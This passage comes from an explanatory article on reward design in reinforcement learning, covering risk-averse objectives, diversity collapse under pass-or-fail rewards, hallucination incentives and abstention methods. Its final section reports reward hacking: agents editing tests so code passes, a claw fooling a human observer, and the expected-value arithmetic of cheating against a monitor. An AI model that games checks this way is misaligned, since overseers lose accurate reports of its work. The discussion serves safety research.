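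With a penalty of 0.1 for being destroyed, CVaR at 5% is −0.1 for the risky move and −0.02 for the safe one, so a CVaR objective now favours the safe move. But refusing to take part has a CVaR of 0, which is better still, so a designer has to combine CVaR with the average return or use it as a constraint.

Neither move now dominates the other, because the risky one wins more often but the safe one survives more often. Under a weaker test, second-order dominance, one move dominates if every risk-averse agent would prefer it. The safe move passes this test only when the penalty reaches about 0.17, the same threshold as before.

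Some designers use the opposite kind of objective and encourage risk, for example when they need only one good answer from many attempts.

Risk-averse objectives can also make learning harder. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, point out that applying a risk measure to the total return usually forces the designer to give the whole reward at the end of the episode, so the agent gets no intermediate rewards. An earlier alternative penalises the agent when a reward differs from the overall average, but this also penalises predictable changes in reward over time.

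They demonstrated the problem with a simulated trader who has five days to sell a million shares. Selling everything at once removes the uncertainty about future prices but brings a large immediate loss. An extremely cautious trader should accept that loss, but under the earlier objective the agent never did, because the loss made its rewards uneven. Cacciamani and colleagues instead compare each reward with the average for that step. With this change, the most cautious agents sold everything at once.

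The new objective also had side effects in a grid world. The agent has up to 35 steps to reach a goal worth 35. It loses 1 on each ordinary step and 35 if it hits an obstacle, which ends the episode. On 8% of steps it moves at random. The most risk-averse agents headed straight into an obstacle rather than taking a long route around. Wandering at a safe distance for the whole episode would also have lost them 35, with a small chance of hitting an obstacle later and losing even more, so ending the episode immediately made the loss more predictable without making it larger.

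Moderately risk-averse agents still took the narrow passage between the obstacles, then made two unnecessary moves near the goal. Random moves often delayed the agents, so arriving later made the timing of their reward more predictable, but it did not make the route safer. Cacciamani and colleagues tried two other versions of the penalty that were more lenient towards unexpectedly high rewards. At some settings, the agents took a longer, safer route to the goal, but at others they still made unnecessary moves.

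## What does a pass-or-fail reward do to the range of answers a language model tries?

Developers also train language models on a form of win-or-loss reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier marks each of the model's answers 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics the verifier compares the final result with a known solution, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. This training makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt. It can also make the model's attempts more alike, which matters to anyone who draws a hundred answers and keeps one that passes.

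### Sixteen answers to one question

According to Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the dominant algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. For each question the model writes a group of answers, say 16, and each answer gets the weight

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The update then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its weight. If one answer in 16 is right, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The right answer gets a weight of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26, so the single success counts as much as the 15 failures together. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the weights would be +0.94 and −0.06, about a quarter as large. With 15 right answers and one wrong one, each right answer gets +0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87.

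If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. An agent that always wins or never wins also learns nothing.

### One right answer is enough

Suppose a question has ten correct solutions. A model that always writes the same one and a model that spreads its answers over all ten both earn 1 on every attempt, so, as Dymetman points out, the reward does not push training toward the varied model.

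In practice, training tends to favour whichever correct answer is already more common. Suppose a simple policy has one adjustable number for each possible answer. It gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise, so its average reward is 0.3. The gradient for each number is the answer's frequency times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for A and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for B. The update therefore widens A's lead over B, even though both answers are equally correct.

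Many developers add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model drifts from the one they started with. In theory this solves the problem, because the policy with the best combined score multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so A stays twice as common as B.

Real models may be unable to represent that ideal policy. Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and is right when the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are right, and the starting model is right 35% of the time. But the trained model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last symbol can't depend directly on the first. With a moderate penalty, 97% of its outputs were 000, 111 or 222. With half that penalty, 97% were 000. The same kind of model could have stayed much closer to the ideal mix, but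 the closest match by one measure was right only 39% of the time. Dymetman presents the collapse as a tendency, not a mathematical guarantee for large models.

### The dispute over pass@k

The usual measure of range is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at larger k. Suppose a model solves each of two questions 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate on one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. With seven attempts per question, however, the original model averages 52% and the trained model 50%. With 100 attempts, the original model almost always solves both questions, while the trained model solves only one.

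Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

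Some of those extra successes could have been lucky guesses, since the verifier checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The base model produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training without outside help can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model can already do. It also argues that concentrating on the best answer helps on easy questions, but that the model needs to keep a variety of answers on borderline ones.

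Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a conditional version of this argument. Liu assumes that a model has a fixed set of strategies, shared across questions, and that training changes only how often the model uses each one. If each strategy solves some questions that no other strategy can, any change that raises average success must lower success on at least one question, because using one strategy more means using another less. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest questions, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model at large k. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every question, the model can switch to it without lowering its success on any question.

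Liu says the theorem settles the question, but its assumptions include much of what the two sides disagree about. The theorem applies only if the strategies never improve and the model never discovers a new one, so it doesn't cover a model that gets better at algebra by practising it.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides direct evidence that training can also extend a model's range. It followed questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable, but as it continued, the model increasingly lost the ability to solve questions that had been solvable. Training only on the hardest group of questions, where all eight sampled answers had failed, raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Training on groups with more successes could lower it. The model can learn nothing from the hardest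 questions until an attempt succeeds, so the gain presumably came from rare successes later in training.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) added help from a teacher on a small number of questions near the limit of the model's ability. Groups in which every answer had failed then had some successes, and pass@256 improved more consistently than with ordinary training. The result is useful to developers, but it is weaker evidence about what the reward does, because some of the new reasoning came from the teacher.

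The two sides may also mean different things by "solvable". If a base model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 3% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 1 in 100, that chance rises to 92%. One side may call the question newly solvable because pass@256 went up so much, while the other may say the base model could already solve it, though rarely.

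### Rewarding the best of several attempts

A designer who expects users to make several attempts can reward the model for the best one. Suppose a model can attack a question with algebra or with a diagram. Algebra is the only method that works on 60% of questions and a diagram is the only one that works on the other 40%, but the model can't tell which kind of question it has. If it uses algebra with probability p on each of two independent attempts, at least one attempt succeeds with probability

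0.6 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.4 × [1 − p²]

This is highest at p = 0.6. A formula in GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the best mix for any number of attempts:

| Attempts | Best share of algebra | At least one success | Success on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 52% |
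| 3 | 55% | 88% | 51% |
| 10 | 51% | 99.9% | 50% |

If the model always used algebra, its chance of success would stay at 60% however many attempts it made. Mixing methods helps because if algebra fails once on a question, it will fail every time on that question. If algebra instead had an independent 60% chance of working on each attempt at any question, at least one of two algebra attempts would succeed 84% of the time, and switching to diagrams would only lower the chance of success.

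Rewarding success across several attempts doesn't reward variety in itself. As GX-Chen and colleagues note, a model that always writes the same correct answer still has the best possible pass@k. On a single question, pass@k always rises with the chance of success per attempt, so it ranks policies the same way as the plain reward. The rankings differ only when the model has to give up some success on one question to gain success on another.

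A designer who wants varied answers to the same question has to reward variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with four separate rewards, each for a correct answer of a different length, and scored each group of answers by its best result on each reward. The model then wrote correct answers of all four lengths. A model trained on the same rewards in the ordinary way wrote mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters and was no more accurate.

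### MaxRL

Training directly on pass@k multiplies a question's learning signal by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's current success rate on that question. With k = 16, the multiplier is 13.8 for a question the model solves 1% of the time and about 0.0005 for one it solves half the time. The model almost stops learning from questions long before it can answer them reliably on the first attempt.

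MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoids choosing a single k. It aims to maximise log p instead of p, and

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term with power k is the chance that k attempts all fail, divided by k. Maximising log p therefore raises pass@k for every k, with less weight on larger k. Ordinary training keeps only the first term, which corresponds to pass@1.

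The change to the algorithm is small. MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, the answers get these weights:

| Right answers | GRPO: each right answer | GRPO: each wrong answer | MaxRL: each right answer | MaxRL: each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +15 | −1 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.07 | −1 |
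| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MaxRL puts much more weight on rare successes. GRPO also increases the weight on questions the model has nearly mastered, and the paper suggests this may contribute to the loss of range in the model's answers.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four sets of questions. At large k, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight comparisons, and its pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's. With a perfect verifier, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same success rate. In a separate test, a much smaller model trained for 50 passes over one set of school mathematics problems. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook it after about 30.

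These gains are consistent with Liu's theorem. GRPO apparently fell short of the best available trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k, so a new objective could improve both.

### TailRL and risky rewrites

Many tasks have a score instead of a right answer. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to scores between 0 and 1. Its method, TailRL, treats every threshold as a pass mark and maximises the average of log P(score > threshold) over all thresholds. The answers that pass a threshold share one unit of credit, so if only one answer reaches a high score, it gets all the credit for the thresholds that the others miss.

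They tested it on making C++ programs run faster. The reward was the rewritten program's speed-up over the original, or 0 if its output was wrong, so copying the original earned 1. At the start, 74.4% of the model's attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

Suppose that partway through training, a group of 16 programs contains eight wrong ones, seven copies and one that runs three times as fast as the copies. GRPO gives the fast program a weight of +3.04, each copy +0.48 and each wrong program −0.80. TailRL, scaled to match, gives them +31, −1 and −3, so it reduces the probability of copying, which GRPO increases.

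In the experiment, models trained with GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, ended up copying the original program. More than 98% of their programs were correct, with an average reward just under 1. The model trained with TailRL kept producing risky rewrites, and fewer of its programs were correct, but its average reward reached 2.92. On average, its best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO.

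An agent that maximised its average reward should also have preferred the risky rewrites, since 2.92 is well above 1, so the models trained with GRPO and RLOO didn't settle on copying because of any preference for caution in their objective. They learned early to copy, which was reliable, and then stopped producing the rare successes from which they could have learned something better.

TailRL's advantage was largest where good results were rare. In maze tasks, it improved a model that initially found the shortest path once in 10,000 attempts, while GRPO and RLOO did not reliably improve such weak models. The differences between the three methods narrowed when the starting model was better. PKPO, a method that trains on the best of a chosen number of attempts, also improved the weak models, but models trained with TailRL still found the shortest path more often on the first attempt. When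 the task was to click the right place on a screenshot, models trained with TailRL and RLOO did about equally well on the first click, but the TailRL models needed four or eight attempts, depending on the model, to match the RLOO models' success with 1,024.

### Cutting a score to pass or fail

Ramasubramanian and colleagues also measured what a designer loses by turning a score into a pass mark. Their models drew a box around an object in a photograph. The score was the overlap between this box and the correct one, divided by the area the two boxes cover together. One model learned from the full score through TailRL. Two others learned through MaxRL from a reward of 1 for any score above 0.5 or above 0.75. The table shows the approximate share of photographs in which each model passed a given standard:

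| Training reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Pass mark of 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Pass mark of 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

Each model did well up to its own pass mark and poorly beyond it. With a pass mark of 0.5, a box that scores 0.51 earns the same reward as a perfect one, so training doesn't push the model to improve it, just as training on wins alone doesn't push a Go program to protect extra points. Making more attempts per photograph during training didn't solve the problem, because the reward still didn't distinguish between passing boxes.

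A graded reward can also speed up learning without changing the final result much. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2026) trained a model to stop mentioning certain people and facts. Rewards that fell gradually with each forbidden mention produced a similar level of forgetting up to three times faster than a reward that was zero after any mention, but after 1,500 training steps the pass-or-fail version had forgotten about as much as the others.

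### Discovery problems

In some problems only the single best result counts. A researcher who wants the fastest program for a graphics chip doesn't mind if thousands of attempts fail. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, keep training a model on one such problem and return the best solution it finds. Instead of the average reward, they use an entropic objective, which can be written as

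(1/β) · log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains that this equals the average reward as β approaches zero and the maximum reward as β grows without limit. Suppose a safe approach always scores 1, and a risky one scores 2 in a tenth of attempts and 0 otherwise. The risky approach averages only 0.2, but the objective prefers it once β is above about 2.2.

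A large β makes early training unstable, while a small one leaves almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements are tiny. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjust β during training. They compared the alternatives on a graphics-chip program for which the best human version took 1,371 microseconds:

| Training objective | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Entropic, β adjusted | 1,203 |
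| Entropic, β fixed | 1,484 |
| Average reward | 1,986 |
| No training | 2,061 |

All four versions could build on earlier solutions, and this ability mattered even more than the objective. When the model with adjusted β had to start from scratch each time, its best program took 5,274 microseconds. The researchers acknowledge that more tuning might help the weaker versions.

Favouring high scores is also different from exploring widely. *CURIO* (2026) cautions that a large β can steer a model away from ideas that score badly now but could lead to better ones.

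### When risky answers are worth having

Training for the best of many attempts makes sense when a reliable checker can pick out the good result and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Both conditions hold for programs with thorough tests and for proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can check line by line.

The checker has to be very accurate if successes are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the checker wrongly passes 1% of bad answers. On average, 1,000 attempts produce one correct answer and about ten wrong ones that pass, and more attempts don't improve that ratio. Training against the same checker could worsen the ratio, since the model may learn to produce answers that fool the checker.

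If an agent acts once and nobody checks the result, only the chance of success on that attempt matters. The mix of algebra and diagrams that is best for two attempts succeeds 52% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 60% for algebra alone. MaxRL's results show that gaining range doesn't always reduce first-attempt accuracy, but TailRL's programs were wrong more often than GRPO's copies. TailRL's model is the better choice for a developer who tests 1,024 rewrites and keeps the fastest correct one, but the copy may be better if the system installs the first rewrite without testing it, because it at least leaves a working program in place.

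## Why do pass-or-fail rewards teach language models to guess?

A verifier that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. If a model has a chance q of being right, answering gets an average reward of q and abstaining gets 0, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, has a higher average reward than abstaining.

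In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under pass-or-fail grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

The group-normalised update used to train many language models reinforces this incentive. Suppose 16 attempts at a question include one right answer, five abstentions and ten wrong answers. The abstentions and the wrong answers all get the same negative weight. If no attempt is right, every weight is zero. So the update can make abstaining less likely but never more likely.

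### A charge for errors

The remedy is to subtract something for a wrong answer. Let t be the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t). The average reward for answering is then

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is above t. A model with a 60% chance of being right faces these choices:

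| Threshold t | Charge for an error | Average reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty at a confidence threshold t of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. Giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error leads to the same choices as the penalty.

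School examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the confidence threshold for answering in the question, so that a model can limit its guessing to cases where it is harmless.

### Tests and training

Kalai and colleagues' argument is mostly about the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine marked answers only as right or wrong. Developers choose training data, algorithms and finished models partly by such scores, so a method that reduces errors by having the model abstain can appear to make it worse.

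Their later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), demonstrates this with four leading models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a ranking by accuracy would penalize the change. The experiment changed how the models were used and scored, without training them.

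Language models start guessing before any reinforcement learning, while they are learning to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this training alone produces errors about facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A pass-or-fail reward then gives the model no reason to stop guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can still avoid such errors by abstaining.

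### Three rewards for three outcomes

Direct evidence about training comes from experiments that changed the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. For comparison, they trained the same models with 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. All training used one set of factual questions, and these are averages over four tests in which the models could consult retrieved documents:

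| Model | Further training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| Llama | Pass-or-fail | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| Llama | Three-valued | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen | None | 38.6% | 14.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen | Pass-or-fail | 47.9% | 2.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen | Three-valued | 37.6% | 47.8% | 14.6% |

Pass-or-fail training nearly eliminated abstention in both Llama and Qwen. The models also learned to find more right answers, so errors didn't always increase, and Llama made fewer mistakes than before. Without documents to consult, however, error rates rose from 53.1% to 63.3% for Llama and from 61.4% to 70.6% for Qwen.

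The three-valued reward cut errors by more than half, but it also produced fewer right answers than pass-or-fail training. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model trained this way abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5%. The pass-or-fail version was wrong on nearly all of them.

### The right charge depends on the use

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a, answering pays when q is above (1 + a)/2, so values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. They concluded that 0 works best, but they judged the models by right answers minus wrong ones, a score that already assumes a charge of 1. Rescoring their Llama results with other charges changes the winner:

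| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, no charge | Score, charge of 1 | Score, charge of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | **57.7** | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6 | **37.2** | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5 | 34.7 | **3.1** |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. A developer who trains a model with a fixed penalty decides for every user how heavily to weigh a wrong answer.

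### Stating a confidence

One way round this is for the model to answer every time and say how likely it is to be right, leaving the user to decide whether that is good enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards: Training LMs to Reason About Their Uncertainty*, trained models to do this with the reward

R = c − (s − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. They call the method RLCR.

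Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being right. Claiming certainty earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of −0.8, while stating 10% confidence earns an average of 0.01. If the chance of being right is q, stating q earns q² on average, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with an honest confidence. The Brier score alone would be a poor reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

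They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on those tests |
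|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass-or-fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Pass-or-fail training reduced the model's calibration error on the questions it had practised, presumably because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. On unfamiliar tests, accuracy hardly changed and the error grew. In a second experiment, with mathematics problems, calibration error was 0.26 after pass-or-fail training and 0.10 after RLCR, at almost the same accuracy.

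Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the pass-or-fail model to think about its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. But RLCR doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers, so a user who ignores the stated confidence gains almost nothing. RLCR's error rate on the practised questions was 37.9%, compared with 37.0% for the pass-or-fail model. Damani and colleagues didn't test abstention.

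### Putting the threshold in the prompt

The other way is to tell the model the confidence threshold t and let it decide whether to answer, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. An earlier training method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, did this with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, but the model behaved the same whatever threshold it was given.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the update rule. Suppose that half of a group of attempts abstain and half are wrong. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then gives each abstention a weight of +1 and each error −1, whether the penalty for an error was 1 or 9. The update therefore loses the size of the penalty, which is the only thing that distinguishes one threshold from another. The size affects the update only in groups that contain right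 answers, errors and abstentions, and those were rare.

Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. In this example, the weights are +0.5 and −0.5 with a penalty of 1, and +4.5 and −4.5 with a penalty of 9. Large weights can make training unstable, so RLEC gradually scales down all the rewards for a given threshold t until they are multiplied by 1 − t. At t = 0.9, the reward eventually becomes 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for an error, and answering still has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

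He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 mathematics and factual questions and tested it on eight sets of questions. As the requested threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The share of all questions it answered wrongly therefore fell from roughly 26% to 10%. Models trained with pass-or-fail rewards, the three-valued reward or the earlier method hardly responded to the threshold. The model trained with RLEC also stopped responding to it when the researchers put the division back into the method.

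When told to answer everything, the model was still right 57.4% of the time, almost as often as after pass-or-fail training (58.2%). But 81% is well short of the 90% requested. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of its targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points across thresholds, compared with 4.5 for pass-or-fail training.

### Models that abstain too much

Penalising errors can also make a model abstain too much. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that with the three-valued reward, a model can learn to abstain before it has learned to answer. Early in training, many groups contain only errors and abstentions, and in those groups the update always favours abstaining. In one set of runs with small batches, the model soon abstained on every question and so stopped learning.

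Their alternative changes the reward according to the group. If at least one attempt is right, abstaining is penalised as heavily as an error. If none is right, abstaining earns +1. During the first stage of training, half the questions use an ordinary pass-or-fail reward to encourage the model to try. They trained on questions from a set called NaturalQuestions, with these results on held-out ones:

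| Training | Llama: right | Llama: abstained | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Pass-or-fail | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Three-valued | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

The three-valued reward roughly halved Qwen's right answers, which supports the complaint about excessive caution. KARL recovered them but also produced more errors. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability score they took from earlier work. KARL scores higher than the three-valued reward on right answers minus wrong ones for Llama (26.0 to 23.4), but lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8).

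KARL's rule for deciding what a model knows is generous, because one correct attempt is enough for the reward to discourage abstaining. With eight attempts, a question that the model answers correctly only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of meeting that standard. The rule is therefore better suited to users who can tolerate errors.

Using only pass-or-fail rewards in the first stage caused the opposite problem. The model stopped abstaining altogether, and it never started again because the second stage had no abstentions to reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, also adapts the reward. Abstaining earns more on questions the model usually gets wrong, and the reward for abstaining falls if training starts to collapse.

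### Errors that aren't guesses

A penalty for errors can change a model's answer only if the model has some sign that the answer might be wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, He and colleagues' smaller model was right less than 5% of the time when it had to answer. RLEC made it abstain more often, but the accuracy of its answers still fell short of the requested thresholds by an average of 38 percentage points, almost the same gap as after pass-or-fail training.

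Other errors come from a lack of skill. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts the letters correctly, so here better reasoning helps more than abstaining.

But reasoning can also introduce errors. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and found that R1 answered truthfully 45.2% of the time, compared with 53.0% for V3. Comparing two released models can't isolate the effect of the reward. But Li and Ng also point out that a pass-or-fail reward can't correct a confident mistake, because a model learns nothing when all its attempts fail.

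Li and Ng's remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the result. A second model compares each sentence with reference documents and scores it +1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. Training then reinforces supported sentences and discourages contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer is right. Li and Ng trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 factual questions checked in this way and 8,000 mathematics problems with the ordinary reward. Truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 35.7% to 75.5%.

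Some of that gain would have come from any training on those problems, though ordinary pass-or-fail training on the same data did worse on the mathematics and on a test of spotting false answers. Li and Ng didn't measure abstention or calibration, so the model may have learned to get more facts right without learning when to abstain. The method also needs reference documents, which a developer won't have for every question.

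### Betting and prompts

Language models also take bad risks when they gamble for money, but the best-known experiments tested the effect of prompts, not training rewards. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 and a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. Each bet lost 10% of the stake on average, so the best way to keep the money was to stop immediately. Depending on the model, 0% to 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy when bets were fixed at $10, compared with 5% to 72% when the model could choose any bet from $5 to $100.

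In a second game, the models chose between stopping and three losing gambles with different spreads. Telling them to maximise the reward made no difference on its own, and they went bankrupt in about 19% of games either way. Asking them to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate to about 36%. It also made them choose the gamble with the widest spread more often, although that gamble lost at least as much on average as the one with the narrowest.

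Guessing is the best response to a pass-or-fail reward. Most of this betting can't be justified that way, because it lowers the average final balance. A target could justify some of it, since a gambler who needs to reach a fixed sum at bad odds has a better chance with large bets. But models asked to set targets raised them during play in almost half of games, compared with 11–17% of games without that request, and a gambler who keeps raising the target has no point at which to stop.

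## When does the pursuit of a win turn into cheating?

The boat that circled a lagoon instead of finishing its race was exploiting the game's scoring. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers had assumed a high score would mean a well-driven race, but the boat scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course. DeepMind (2020) classes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that isn't potential-based, the same fault that sent the bicycle round in circles.

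A reward for finishing first would have closed that loophole, but something still has to check whether an agent has won, and anything that satisfies the check earns the reward. The check is simple in a racing game, because the game records which boat crossed the line first, but most other tasks have no such clear marker of success. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) explains that if a company asks an agent to repair a program and rewards it when the tests pass, the agent can earn the reward by repairing the program or by changing the tests.

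People can also misjudge success. OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy for the boat's behavior, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a simulated claw that fooled a human observer by hovering in front of the ball it was supposed to grab. A pure win-or-loss reward leaves no intermediate rewards to exploit, but an agent can still exploit any flaw in how a win is judged.

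### The arithmetic of cheating

Suppose an agent can work honestly on a task, with a reward of 1 for success, or try a cheat that passes the check 60% of the time. A separate monitor catches 30% of cheats, whether or not they pass, and a cheat that it catches earns −c. The average reward for cheating is then

0.6 × 0.7 − 0.3c = 0.42 − 0.3c

The average reward for honest work is simply its chance of success:

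| Penalty c | Cheating | Honest work on a hard task (5% success) | Honest work on an easier task (50% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, cheating is the better choice on the hard task but not on the easier one. Honest work becomes better on the hard task only when the penalty c exceeds 0.37/0.3, or about 1.2. If the task is impossible, c has to exceed 1.4. Without a penalty, the check would have to pass fewer than about 7% of cheats on the hard task to make honest work the better choice.

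Cheating is most tempting when an agent is unlikely to succeed honestly, just as gambling is most tempting to a player who is behind. But unlike a successful gamble, which wins the game, successful cheating leaves the task undone.

A 60% pass rate for hacks is realistic. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* examined models' attempts at GSO, a benchmark in which they have to make software run faster. On average, 30% of the solutions were hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. If both figures refer to the same set of attempts, 60% of the hacks passed the tests.

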